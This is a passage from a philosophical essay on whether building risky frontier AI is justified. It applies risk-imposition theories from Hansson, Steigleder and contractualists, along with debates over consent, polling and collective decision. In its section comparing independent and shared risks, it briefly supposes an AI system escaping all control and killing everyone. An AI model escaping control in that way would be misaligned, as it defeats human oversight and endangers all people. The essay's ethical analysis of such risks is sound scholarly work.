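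Giving up the right altogether also has a drawback. The obvious alternative is to add up everyone's benefits, subtract everyone's risks, and permit whatever has a positive sum. Hansson objects that this makes any loss to one person acceptable if other people gain enough. He describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total damage to health. The neighbours bear all of that damage and receive only a small share of the benefits, but neither fact affects the sum.

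In another of Hansson's cases, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion straight afterwards. Or the manager can vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed. The expected deaths are

repairman: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

neighbours: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

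Anyone who wants to minimize expected deaths has to send in the repairman. Hansson thinks that a rational manager may refuse, because it would be unfair to expose one man to nearly all the danger. Some people will disagree, since ten expected deaths are a lot to accept in order to be fair to one person. The factory case is more persuasive, because the neighbours there are put at risk to make money for other people rather than to save lives.

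### A probability limit or a payment

One way to avoid paralysis is to apply the right only above a certain probability of harm. It would then forbid firing a possibly loaded pistol but allow driving past someone's house. Nozick saw that this fits badly with how people normally think about rights. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even though the loss is trivial. If rights have no lower limit for small harms that are certain, it seems arbitrary to introduce one for large harms that are improbable. *Risk Ethics* adds that a fixed limit ignores the benefits of taking the risk. A one-in-ten-thousand risk of killing a bystander might be acceptable for an ambulance on its way to an emergency but not for a street race.

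A limit that rises with the benefit avoids that objection, but then somebody has to decide how far it rises, which is the problem the limit was supposed to solve. Whether a risk exceeds the limit also depends on how people describe the group at risk. Oberdiek notes that coal miners in West Virginia face much higher risks than the average resident of coal country, and argues that anyone who imposes a risk should describe it in its gravest form. In Jotwell, Simons asks how far to take this, since miners who are inattentive or already ill face even higher risks. A similar choice would arise with a hacking model. The risk might be tiny for an average citizen but a hundred times greater for a patient on a ventilator in a hospital with outdated software.

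Another response is to let people impose risks as long as they pay compensation. David McCarthy defends a right against all risk impositions but denies that the right is absolute, so a driver may override it and then owe compensation. If drivers owe compensation for the exposure itself, every trip to the shops leaves them owing tiny amounts to thousands of people along the route, and working out who owes what would prevent driving about as effectively as a ban. If drivers owe compensation only when someone gets hurt, the scheme is workable, but people who were exposed and not hurt get nothing, although McCarthy's view implies that the driver infringed their rights too.

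A more serious limit of payment is that nobody can compensate the dead. Even when full repair is possible, it doesn't make every risk acceptable. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines someone who points a revolver with five bullets in its six chambers at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger once, and pays for any damage. This is clearly wrong however much the gunman pays, because he treats the stranger's legs as something he may use for a fee.

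### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson assumes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He then asks what can override it, instead of looking for a probability at which the right begins. He reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules.

Hansson allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He asks for more than benefits that outweigh the risk, because those benefits might all go to somebody else. But requiring each risky act to benefit the person it endangers would be too strict, because a stranger's driving is of no use to the people he drives past. Drivers can still justify the risk to one another by exchange, since each gains more from being allowed to drive than he loses from the others' driving. People can also exchange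 different kinds of risk. A woman who lives beside a paint factory may never buy paint, but she may use medicines from a factory whose neighbours paint their houses.

That still leaves out fairness. Suppose one class of workers has safe, comfortable jobs while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. This system works to everyone's advantage, but few people would call it just. Hansson's final rule, proposed in 2003 and restated in 2004, is that people may expose someone to a risk only if the exposure is "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". By "equitable" he means that she also receives a fair share of the advantages.

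Under ordinary risk analysis, a person who imposes a risk only has to show that it is acceptable in general. Hansson's rule also requires them to show sufficient reasons why a particular individual, whom he calls Ms Smith, should be exposed to it.

### Road traffic and frontier AI

Road traffic is the standard example of a risk that people fairly impose on one another. A driver endangers other drivers, who endanger him in return. The exchange is imperfect because many pedestrians and cyclists never drive, but they still eat food delivered by lorry and may need an ambulance. They can also vote for speed limits, and anyone who is hit can usually identify the driver and claim on his insurance.

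Frontier AI lacks most of this. A few companies decide whether to build the most capable systems, and a mistake or theft at any one of them could endanger people on every continent. A nurse in Nairobi can't impose a comparable risk on OpenAI's shareholders, and she has no vote on the laws that govern the company. If a criminal uses a stolen model to shut down her hospital, she may never learn which model it was or who owes compensation.

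The developers' best reply is that fairness depends on who shares the benefits as well as who creates the danger. Only a few companies make vaccines, and most people who benefit never put those companies at risk in return. Hansson's rule allows this because it does not require people to impose equal risks on one another. AI also has widely shared benefits. After OpenAI's researchers found flaws in Firefox, Mozilla began to repair them, which made everyone who uses the browser a little safer, including people who have never heard of GPT-6 Cyber. If AI helps produce a cure for malaria, the nurse in Nairobi may well gain more than the shareholders do.

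This reply shows that a one-sided risk can be fair, but the developers still have to show that theirs is. They have to compare the nurse's prospects with and without the particular capability, because she could have the malaria drug without a model that attacks browsers. They also have to show that the benefits reach her, and hoping that they eventually will is weak evidence. Mozilla's repairs reach most browsers automatically, but a hospital that runs ten-year-old software may never install the fixes for it. Its patients would face attackers with better tools and gain little from the better defences.

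Oberdiek offers a broader defense of imposing risks. An Amish farmer who rejects cars and planes may complain that he bears their risks without benefiting, but he probably accepts other activities with similar risks and benefits, and everyone benefits from being allowed to impose some risk. In Jotwell, Simons finds this promising but worries that it implicitly brings back the adding-up of different people's gains and losses that Oberdiek rejects. The defense also gives little help to AI developers, because almost nothing a farmer does could kill a large part of humanity.

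### Risks that people can control

Steigleder doesn't think that exchange explains why people may drive, partly because it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists who don't drive. He points out that banning a risky act is certain to restrict the person who wanted to do it, whereas the act might have harmed nobody. He therefore proposes two principles. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others. If these rights conflict, protecting the people exposed normally comes first, because only the person who acts can choose whether to create the danger.

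He then separates risks that are generally permitted, which he calls F-risks (F for freedom), from risks that are generally forbidden, which he calls W-risks (W for well-being). Most F-risks are minor. Someone who drinks coffee while reading a borrowed book may spill some on it, but that is unlikely if she is careful, and she can buy a new copy if it happens. She should put the coffee away if the book is a signed first edition or she can't afford to replace it.

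An F-risk can also be deadly, if it threatens only individuals and the person taking it can control it. Steigleder includes driving here, because a driver who pays attention and obeys sensible traffic rules can be sufficiently sure of not running anyone over. That is plausible for a single trip, but less so for driving as a whole. Even careful drivers have heart attacks and burst tyres, and in a country with millions of them, some are practically certain to kill people every year. Steigleder's test works best for judging one person's conduct, but a frontier developer's decision is more like deciding whether a country should have cars.

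The test still gives a clear result for grave AI risks. Steigleder counts a risk as a W-risk if it could harm a great many people, even if it seems controllable. Filters and monitoring are good reasons to think a catastrophe is less likely, but they can't turn the risk of one into an F-risk. Building the capability is therefore wrong unless the developer has a sufficient reason.

Steigleder accepts three kinds of reason. One is the informed and voluntary agreement of the people exposed, which the next section discusses. Another is that somebody's more important right is at stake in an emergency. For example, firefighters may risk damaging a house to save a person's life. But Steigleder doesn't extend this reason to practices that put some people permanently at risk to help others.

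His third reason, which applies to lasting practices, is what he calls normative inevitability. A society may accept a W-risk if doing so helps to prevent greater risks that nothing safer would prevent. For example, criminal courts sometimes convict innocent people, but people's rights would be much less secure without them. The practice has to leave each person's rights better protected overall, and society has to help those it harms. People who gain more should contribute more to that help.

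The case for GPT-6 Cyber fits this pattern fairly well. Criminals already attack hospitals, and a model that finds security flaws before they do might prevent more attacks than it enables. OpenAI would have to show that this is true and, to meet the necessity test, that defenders had no safer way to get the same protection. A model built mainly to write better marketing copy would not qualify, however much customers valued it, because it wouldn't protect anyone's rights.

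Steigleder's view also helps support the principle that links the premises of the argument against building to its conclusion. The principle requires only the right that Steigleder defends, a right not to be exposed to a grave risk without a sufficient reason. Because this right is weaker than an absolute right against risk, the problem of paralysis doesn't refute the principle. The open question is what counts as a sufficient reason, and especially whether a large benefit to many people can justify a small chance of disaster for each of them.

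### Judging before or after the outcome

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism answers that question without adding up benefits. It holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object to a principle only on her own behalf, so a million people with a headache can't combine their complaints. And nobody can reasonably reject a principle because it burdens her if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Endörfer illustrates this with a man called Bob, whom we could kill to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob would lose his life, while none of the others would suffer more than slight discomfort, so killing him is wrong.

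Contractualists have to decide when to compare people's complaints about a risky act. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a person with a one-in-a-million chance of dying has only a very small complaint. Ex post contractualists consider the harm that the act will foreseeably cause. If somebody is practically certain to die, that person has a full-strength complaint about death, even though nobody can yet tell who it will be.

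Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, tests the two views on a virus that will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Ex post contractualism favours the first vaccine, because death is worse than a paralysed leg. Ex ante contractualism favours the second, as would nearly any parent choosing for one child. Frick argues that a doctor who may give the second vaccine to one child for the child's own sake may do the same for the next, and so on up to a million, and it is hard to see at which child the doctor would begin to do wrong.

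The argument depends on each child getting both the risk and the benefit. Endörfer points out that the case can't be split up in this way if one group gets all the benefits and another bears all the risk. Frontier AI falls somewhere between these two situations. It is a bit like the vaccine for someone who uses a model to learn a language or check a diagnosis, but it may bring only risk to someone who has no internet connection and depends on a poorly protected power grid.

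Ex ante contractualism also seems to permit too much. Suppose scientists could develop a vaccine only by drawing lots among the children and performing fatal experiments on the few who lose. Each child's chance of survival would improve, so none of them would have a reason to object before the draw. Frick blocks this result with his "decomposition test", which requires each separate action in a plan to be justifiable to everyone when someone performs it. The draw may be harmless, but a scientist then has to kill a particular child, and no one could justify that to the child. Giving the risky vaccine passes the test because the doctor does nothing further after the injection.

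AI development also consists of separate decisions to train a model, test it and release it. The decomposition test implies that a company has to justify a release by what its tests of the model have shown, not by how good everyone's prospects looked when training began. But the decomposition test usually can't identify a particular victim, because even after the company has tested the model, nobody knows whom it will harm.

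Ex ante contractualism gives extra weight to victims we can identify. In Frick's miners case, the same money can pay either to rescue one trapped miner or for safety measures that would save more lives among the other miners later. Suppose the measures would reduce the risk of death by 3 percentage points for each of 100 miners. They would save three lives on average, but the trapped miner has the strongest complaint, because he faces almost certain death and each of the others stands to gain only a 3-point reduction in risk. Frick defends giving priority to identified lives as a matter of principle. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), argues that Frick's defence is unsound and that contractualists should adopt an amended ex post view instead. Many people do feel drawn to saving the trapped miner, but it would be worrying if a developer's duties were weaker simply because its victims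 were hard to identify in advance.

### What the person who is hit can claim

Endörfer attacks ex ante contractualism from a different direction, through the question of what we owe people after the risk has turned into harm. He borrows the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when a piece falls off a passing plane. Ten million people live under flight paths as Jeb does, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten of them will be hurt. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of an arm. The airlines could pay that sum to each victim, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths in advance:

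$500,000 × 10⁻⁶ = $0.50

Before any accident, a person who cares only about average payoffs has no reason to prefer one scheme to the other, and would prefer a dollar in advance to either. Ex ante contractualists therefore seem committed to telling Jeb, as he lies in his field, that he has already received his dollar, which Endörfer calls callous.

Defenders of the ex ante view could reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured man anyway. But if that help is worth $500,000, an ex post contractualist could also permit flying, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage of permitting more of ordinary life. If the help covers only a bandage and a lift to hospital, it leaves Jeb far worse off than he needed to be.

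They could also reply that most people are cautious and would prefer insurance to a dollar. Endörfer answers that a larger sum, such as $10,000, would change their minds. But paying $10,000 to each of ten million people costs $100 billion, whereas paying ten victims $500,000 each costs $5 million. If 100 million passengers shared the bill, each would owe $1,000 instead of five cents and could reasonably object. However, a moderately cautious person might give up the insurance for two or three dollars, and then the objection to what happens to Jeb is as strong as before.

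In AI, the equivalent of the dollar is a free chatbot for everyone. For most people, its expected benefit may outweigh the added risk, but a family that loses its savings to an AI-written attack could fairly ask for more than continued access to the chatbot.

Ex post contractualism has the opposite problem. It seems to forbid all ordinary activities that will foreseeably injure someone, such as flying and building houses. Barbara Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues more generally that many contractualist alternatives to aggregation turn out to be aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks.

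Endörfer thinks compensation resolves much of this. If the airlines fully compensate Jeb for his injury, the heaviest remaining burden is the loss of air travel under a ban, so flying is permissible. When a risky practice will kill people, he allows it if more would die under a ban. Ambulances may run red lights even if they occasionally kill someone, because patients would otherwise die on the way to hospital, but they may not do so to deliver medicine for a cold. Some contractualists reject this appeal to numbers. If a ban would not cause anyone a comparable loss, Endörfer accepts that the practice is wrong, and he suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over people's homes.

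For AI, his view seems to permit a medical system that saves more people than it kills and to forbid an AI system that foreseeably kills people to make office work faster. His view thus distinguishes between cases more finely than Fried's charge suggests, though it would also condemn much existing industry.

### Eight thousand deaths or everyone

The theories diverge most sharply over a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of the world's eight billion people. The risks could be independent, as they might be if a food additive caused a rare fatal allergy, or a single event, such as an AI system escaping all control, could have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths applies to both cases. In the first, about 8,000 people would almost certainly die, while in the second either everyone would die or, far more likely, no one would.

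| | Independent risks | One shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Likely result | about 7,800 to 8,200 deaths | no deaths |
| Chance that at least one person dies | practically 100% | 0.0001% |
| Chance that everyone dies | practically zero | 0.0001% |

Someone who counts only expected deaths has to treat the two alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a common criticism of this method that it rules out taking special care to avoid large disasters. A defender can answer that extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, but that adds another loss to the calculation and doesn't change how the method treats the deaths.

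Hansson explains why going by averages is more trustworthy for the additive. The usual argument for this method is that good and bad luck cancel out over many cases. A government that expects 400 road deaths a year without compulsory seat belts and 300 with them can be confident that the belts will save about 100 lives. The average is an excellent forecast for eight billion independent risks, but with one shared event, the actual number of deaths will never be the average of 8,000. Hansson notes that averaging would not work for something like nuclear war even if people made every decision this way, because no amount of good luck elsewhere could make up for it.

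Ex ante contractualism also treats the two cases much alike, since each person has the same chance of dying in both. It allows for some difference, because most people would rather die alone than have their children die too, and each of them can give that reason on her own behalf. But it cannot take into account that there would be eight billion victims.

The strangest result comes from ex post contractualism, which in Endörfer's version is stricter about a near-certain 8,000 deaths than about a small chance of human extinction. Endörfer applies the ban on deadly practices only when the probability that someone dies is reasonably close to one, and lets contractualists discount the complaint in other cases. The additive is almost certain to kill somebody, and that person's complaint counts in full, so the additive is wrong unless it prevents comparable harm. The shared event will almost certainly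 kill nobody, so contractualists may discount the complaint against it.

His definition of foreseeable harm doesn't quite settle the matter. He describes a harm as foreseeable if each of n people has a chance of roughly 1/n of suffering it, and treats this as equivalent to a near-certainty that at least one person will. The two conditions come apart even when the risks are independent. If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the chance that at least one dies is

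1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

which is well short of certainty. When everyone shares one risk, they come apart completely. Each person's one-in-a-million chance is 8,000 times larger than 1/n, so the shared event easily meets the first condition, although it is nowhere near meeting the second. An ex post contractualist who wanted to condemn the gamble with extinction could rely on the expected number of victims, but that would bring back the adding-up that contractualism was meant to replace.

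The views of Hansson and Steigleder do better here, because both depend on what a society does after things go wrong. If the additive kills 8,000 people, the survivors can support the bereaved families and ban the additive. After extinction, nobody would be left to make the distribution fairer, and no society would be left to act as an insurer. Steigleder gives catastrophic risks special moral weight and accepts that precautions against them may have to be excessive rather than too weak, as long as the precautions don't carry catastrophic risks of their own.

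Madeleine Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, bases a moral principle on this difference. In one version, it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle because it would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing. Human extinction is an obvious example, whereas the additive would kill many people without ending humanity. In the other version, it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm that exceeds what people could realistically repair. Risking a cyberattack that shut down one hospital for a day would probably be permissible, since nearby hospitals could take its patients, but risking one that disabled every hospital in a country for a month might not be.

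The principle also suits the available evidence. Hayenhjelm emphasises that people who make decisions about risk are uncertain about the outcomes, their own knowledge and morality. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it is often much easier to tell whether a loss would be permanent.

Read literally, though, a ban on any risk of irreparable loss would still forbid almost all research, because almost any research has some minute chance of contributing to a disaster. Steigleder's pistol example suggests a limit. Smith acted wrongly because a reasonable person would have taken seriously the possibility that the pistol was loaded, whereas nobody needs to have that concern about a banana. On that reading, the constraint applies once there is real evidence that a capability could lead to a permanent loss, such as a developer's own finding that it can't rule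 out such a loss.

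## Whether consent is needed and who could give it

In Häggström's taxi story, the driver asks a passenger and his two closest relatives whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passenger says no. A driver who jumped anyway would wrong the family even if the car landed safely, just as Smith wronged Jones with the empty pistol.

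The jump would be a stupid gamble even if nobody objected, so the story doesn't test consent cleanly. Suppose instead that the only passenger is having a heart attack and will probably die unless the taxi reaches the hospital across the canal. Jumping is now probably the sensible choice, but the driver should still ask, and should wait if the passenger would rather wait for an ambulance. If the passenger says yes, he has accepted the risk and can't complain later that the driver exposed him to it. Similarly, a patient's permission makes a surgeon's cut treatment rather than assault.

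Premise 3 of the argument against building is that the people exposed to the risk haven't consented to it. If they had, a developer would probably need no other excuse. Häggström thinks an AI company has an even stronger duty to hold back than the taxi driver, partly because it doesn't know the odds and has asked almost nobody. But consent is harder to get for AI than the taxi example suggests. A taxi holds a few people who can answer in seconds, and in a real one anyone who disliked the plan could get out, whereas nobody can opt out of the risk of an engineered pandemic.

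### Asking everyone

Explicit consent is given when someone who understands a proposal and is free to refuse it says yes. The Nuremberg Code requires it for experiments on human beings. In ordinary medicine, it replaced the assumption that "doctor knows best" during the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A hospital that wants to try out an AI system for reading X-rays can tell patients how often the system makes mistakes, ask for their consent, and let those who prefer a human doctor have one.

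The philosopher Tom Dougherty, quoted by the University at Buffalo, observes that patients regularly fail to understand basic facts about the treatment they agree to. Informed consent is even harder for a frontier AI developer to obtain, because it doesn't know the probability of a disaster, which is the fact a careful person would most want to hear. Consent may still be possible. The first volunteers for a new drug can accept an unknown risk because the researchers tell them it is unknown. But each volunteer decides only for himself and can leave the trial.

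Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, is a closer parallel. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The Oxford Principles, a well-known set of guidelines, say that researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people they affect. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, doubts that anyone could obtain it. The particles would change the climate for everybody, and if people can't opt out, it is unclear how their agreement could be voluntary.

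### One refusal among eight billion

A developer who managed to ask everyone would face a dilemma that Hansson described in a 2006 paper on which Häggström relies. If each person may refuse, a single refusal stops the project, and there would be 8,000 refusals even if only one person in a million said no. Few railways or power stations would exist under such a rule. But if the project may go ahead despite the refusals, the people who refused are exposed to the risk anyway. Hansson thinks "informed consent" is the wrong name for a procedure that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström agrees that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit engineering projects on this scale.

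Another of Hansson's objections matters at least as much for AI. Under informed consent, people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should also help work out the alternatives. Someone who could only say yes or no to GPT-6 Cyber couldn't ask for a model that finds software flaws without turning them into working attacks. If she said yes, it might only be because she preferred this model to nothing.

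The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends collective informed consent against the veto objection. He thinks a veto is appropriate in some collective decisions, but in the rest he would make each person's say depend on how much she has at stake. It would be odd, for example, if a landowner could forbid others to use a field that means nothing to her when they need it to survive. On this approach, a man who merely dislikes chatbots couldn't stop a medical model, and a dialysis patient whose hospital might be hacked would have more say than a shopkeeper who might lose a day's sales.

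Giving people more say when they have more at stake deals well with trivial refusals but helps less with the gravest risks. If a model could kill everyone, everyone's life is at stake, and it is hard to see why one person should have more say than another. People dying of a disease that the model might cure have their lives at stake too, and many of them would want it built. Somebody would still have to decide how large a majority is enough.

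### Reading consent into what people do

Tacit consent treats certain behaviour as agreement, so nobody needs to be asked. A developer might argue that the millions of people who use ChatGPT have accepted the risks of the technology behind it. They know roughly what it is, nobody forces them to use it, and many have read warnings about it in the news.

Using the product makes almost no difference to the danger. A student who deletes the app is as exposed to AI-assisted hackers as she was before, so her use of it shows little more than that she finds it helpful. She also can't accept the risk on behalf of her grandmother, who has never used a chatbot. Personal data raises the same problem, because a person who agrees to share a contact list exposes everyone on it. Downes, in *When One Affects Many*, summarises Anouk Ruhaak's argument that consent is meaningless if people can't opt out.

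A more ambitious version of the argument is that people who accept cars or nuclear power have thereby accepted any technology that is no riskier. Wong replies that this needs an objective scale for comparing the two risks, and no such scale exists for technologies whose probability of harm nobody knows. The argument also assumes that people apply the same values to every risk. A rock climber may accept a large risk on a cliff and reasonably refuse a much smaller one from a neighbour's chemical store. And since only experts could read the scale, they would end up consenting for everyone else.

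### What a reasonable person would accept

Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree if she could speak, which is called hypothetical consent. A defender of building risky AI might similarly argue that any reasonable person who understood how many lives it could save would accept some risk of catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, faults Bostrom's model for omitting consent, and the surgical comparison makes the omission more noticeable because surgeons ordinarily have to ask for the patient's consent.

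Doctors rely on hypothetical consent only when they can't get actual consent. If a conscious patient refuses an operation, the surgeon may not go ahead on the ground that a more reasonable patient would have agreed. Most members of the public can likewise answer for themselves. Häggström considers the reply that people are confused about their "true preferences" and calls it a kind of paternalism. He also suspects that ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, as is the claim that they would accept such a risk.

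Wong raises a more basic difficulty. Since nobody has actually agreed, all the moral force of hypothetical consent must come from a reasonable person's reasons for agreeing, and one could give those reasons without mentioning consent. A developer who appeals to hypothetical consent is therefore arguing that the benefits justify the risk, which belongs under premise 4. Contractualists also ask what people could reasonably reject, but they ask this to test whether an act is justified and needn't claim that anyone has accepted it.

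### Agreement through institutions

Collective consent is agreement that people give as a body, by voting or through representatives. Suppose the parties in an election disagreed openly about whether companies may build models that can attack well-defended computers, and the winners then passed a law to license such models. The voters would have collectively consented to them.

One objection to treating a vote as consent is that the losing side hasn't agreed to anything. A patient hasn't consented to surgery just because most of the ward voted for it. Even the winners may have agreed to less than it seems. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011) points out that voters very rarely get to vote on a particular policy separately. They choose between parties, so someone who votes for lower taxes may also get a position on AI that she has never heard of. *Democracy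 as Uninformed Non-Consent* argues that democracies can't be a means of consent at all, and that widespread voter ignorance makes the problem worse.

Häggström accepts that collective consent differs from medical consent, but he still thinks AI companies need it. Obtaining it would require elections in which campaigns centred on AI risk and voters were well informed about it, and he found neither condition met in 2025. In his later essay he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket ban, which he finds "a bit much". A majority standard is workable, but it runs into the second half of Hansson's dilemma because the minority would still be exposed to the risk against its will.

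Geoengineering researchers have faced the same choice. As Wong recounts, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed in 2009 that climate experiments should require informed consent. By 2013 they had dropped that requirement and argued instead that a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Wong doesn't choose between the two positions. He thinks the demand for everyone's explicit consent comes from one particular ideal of democracy, in which a decision binds people only if they took part in making it, and that supporters of representative government can reasonably require less.

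Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that other considerations can override the need for consent to solar geoengineering. They are writing about a worsening crisis that governments have been slow to deal with, so their argument would apply best to an AI system built for a comparable emergency. It would be much weaker for a system whose main benefit was faster office work.

Collective consent assemblies may offer an option between holding a general election and asking every person on Earth for consent. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz et al., 2026) proposes them for decisions about personal data, partly because asking each individual isn't always feasible. An assembly could spend weeks on a single AI capability, hear from the developer's critics, and ask for a safer design. That would answer Hansson's complaint about finished proposals, but it would not give people outside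 the assembly a way to refuse.

### People whom a vote would leave out

Children can't vote, and young children can't consent to anything complicated. Parents normally decide for them, but a parent's authority has limits. A mother may accept a dangerous operation that gives her son his best chance of survival, but she has much less right to enter him in a dangerous experiment for the benefit of strangers. So even if every parent in a country voted for a risky AI system, the vote would count as consent on the children's behalf only if the risk was worth taking for the children's own sake.

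Future people can't consent because they don't exist yet. Wong calls the requirement to ask them impossible, and guessing what they would say doesn't help much. Gunderson (2008) says in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that appeals to the presumed consent of future generations have left the debate about inherited genetic changes "mired in philosophical confusion". It seems better to consider their interests directly. For example, a developer can ask whether a model might leave future people in a world with engineered diseases.

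Citizens of countries without frontier AI developers could give or refuse consent, but hardly anyone with power over the companies has to ask them for it. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. A law passed in Washington could express Americans' consent to a model built in California, but not the consent of a nurse in Nairobi. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, argues that unless superintelligence arrives under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits, and gives this as a reason for signing.

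Poorer countries would not necessarily refuse, though. The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* describes a hypothetical coalition that would begin geoengineering from a developing-world perspective if the rich world broke its climate promises and a majority of member states approved. It calls the idea fanciful. Still, a rule requiring everyone's consent would let a rich country block such a coalition, even if that country had far less to lose from a hotter climate. A worldwide veto on medical AI could similarly favour people who already have good doctors.

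### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at more than 50,000.

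Both conditions have to hold, so proof of safety would not be enough without public support. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which leaves out the more unusual condition, public support. The statement doesn't define "strong" or specify which public has to buy in. It also covers only superintelligence, so someone could sign it without objecting to a specialised hacking model.

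The institute released a poll with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that companies intended to build it, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. They were then asked how it should be developed, with answers ranging from "never", through waiting until it was safe and controllable, to following normal business processes or going as quickly as possible.

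| Position on superhuman AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never develop it, or only once it is safe and controllable | 64% (including 30% "never") |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds that only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, which it presents as the status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because the 95% includes undecided people and about 11% who chose normal business processes, an answer that arguably describes the status quo better. The 64% figure is stronger evidence of reluctance, as is the 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development, which only 12% opposed.

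Tegmark's colleague Anthony Aguirre said that no developer had been asking humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did," though their institute had polled only 2,000 Americans. The institute also had an obvious interest in the answer, and a poll's wording can affect its results. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults on similar questions, partly to repeat an earlier YouGov survey. Support for a pause on some AI research was slightly lower than in the YouGov survey, and Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference. About 70% still wanted regulation, although 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

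The 2025 poll considerably weakens the claims of tacit and hypothetical consent. People who used AI every day most often favored regulating it like software, followed by regulating it like pharmaceuticals, so heavy use doesn't imply a wish to leave the companies unregulated. Among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. However, people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development.

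People don't give or refuse consent by answering a poll. Their answers don't authorise anyone to do anything, and respondents might think harder if they did. They are also judging a short description of a technology rather than a particular company, model or safeguard. Some respondents seem to have agreed with policies that contradict each other. Of those who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet the same group's favourite approach was heavy regulation. Even in a perfectly representative sample, respondents can't consent for people outside it, just as a survey of typical patients can't replace the consent of the patient having surgery.

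Even if 64% had wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, a developer couldn't have claimed their consent, let alone everyone else's. But the developer is the one who needs consent, so opponents don't have to prove that the public has refused.

### Whether governments have already answered

The developers' best reply is that elected governments exist to settle such matters. Nobody held a worldwide vote on air travel or asked each citizen to approve the first nuclear power stations. Legislatures made rules, companies followed them, and voters who disliked the result could elect someone else. If a government knows what OpenAI and Anthropic are building and allows it, the companies can fairly say that they aren't the right people to overrule it. The poll gives this reply some support, because many respondents seem willing to delegate decisions about advanced AI. They most often wanted international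 scientific organisations and national regulators to decide, and put technology companies fourth.

This is a good argument for letting governments decide, but it doesn't show that they have. If a legislature has never debated a capability, it hasn't approved it, and society at most tolerates the risk. A law that licensed a particular kind of model after open debate about what it could do would be much stronger evidence of approval. It still wouldn't be consent in the medical sense, because it would bind people who voted against it. A developer could admit that and, following Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, claim legitimate authority instead. Premise 3 would remain true, and the licence would count as a possible justification under premise 4.

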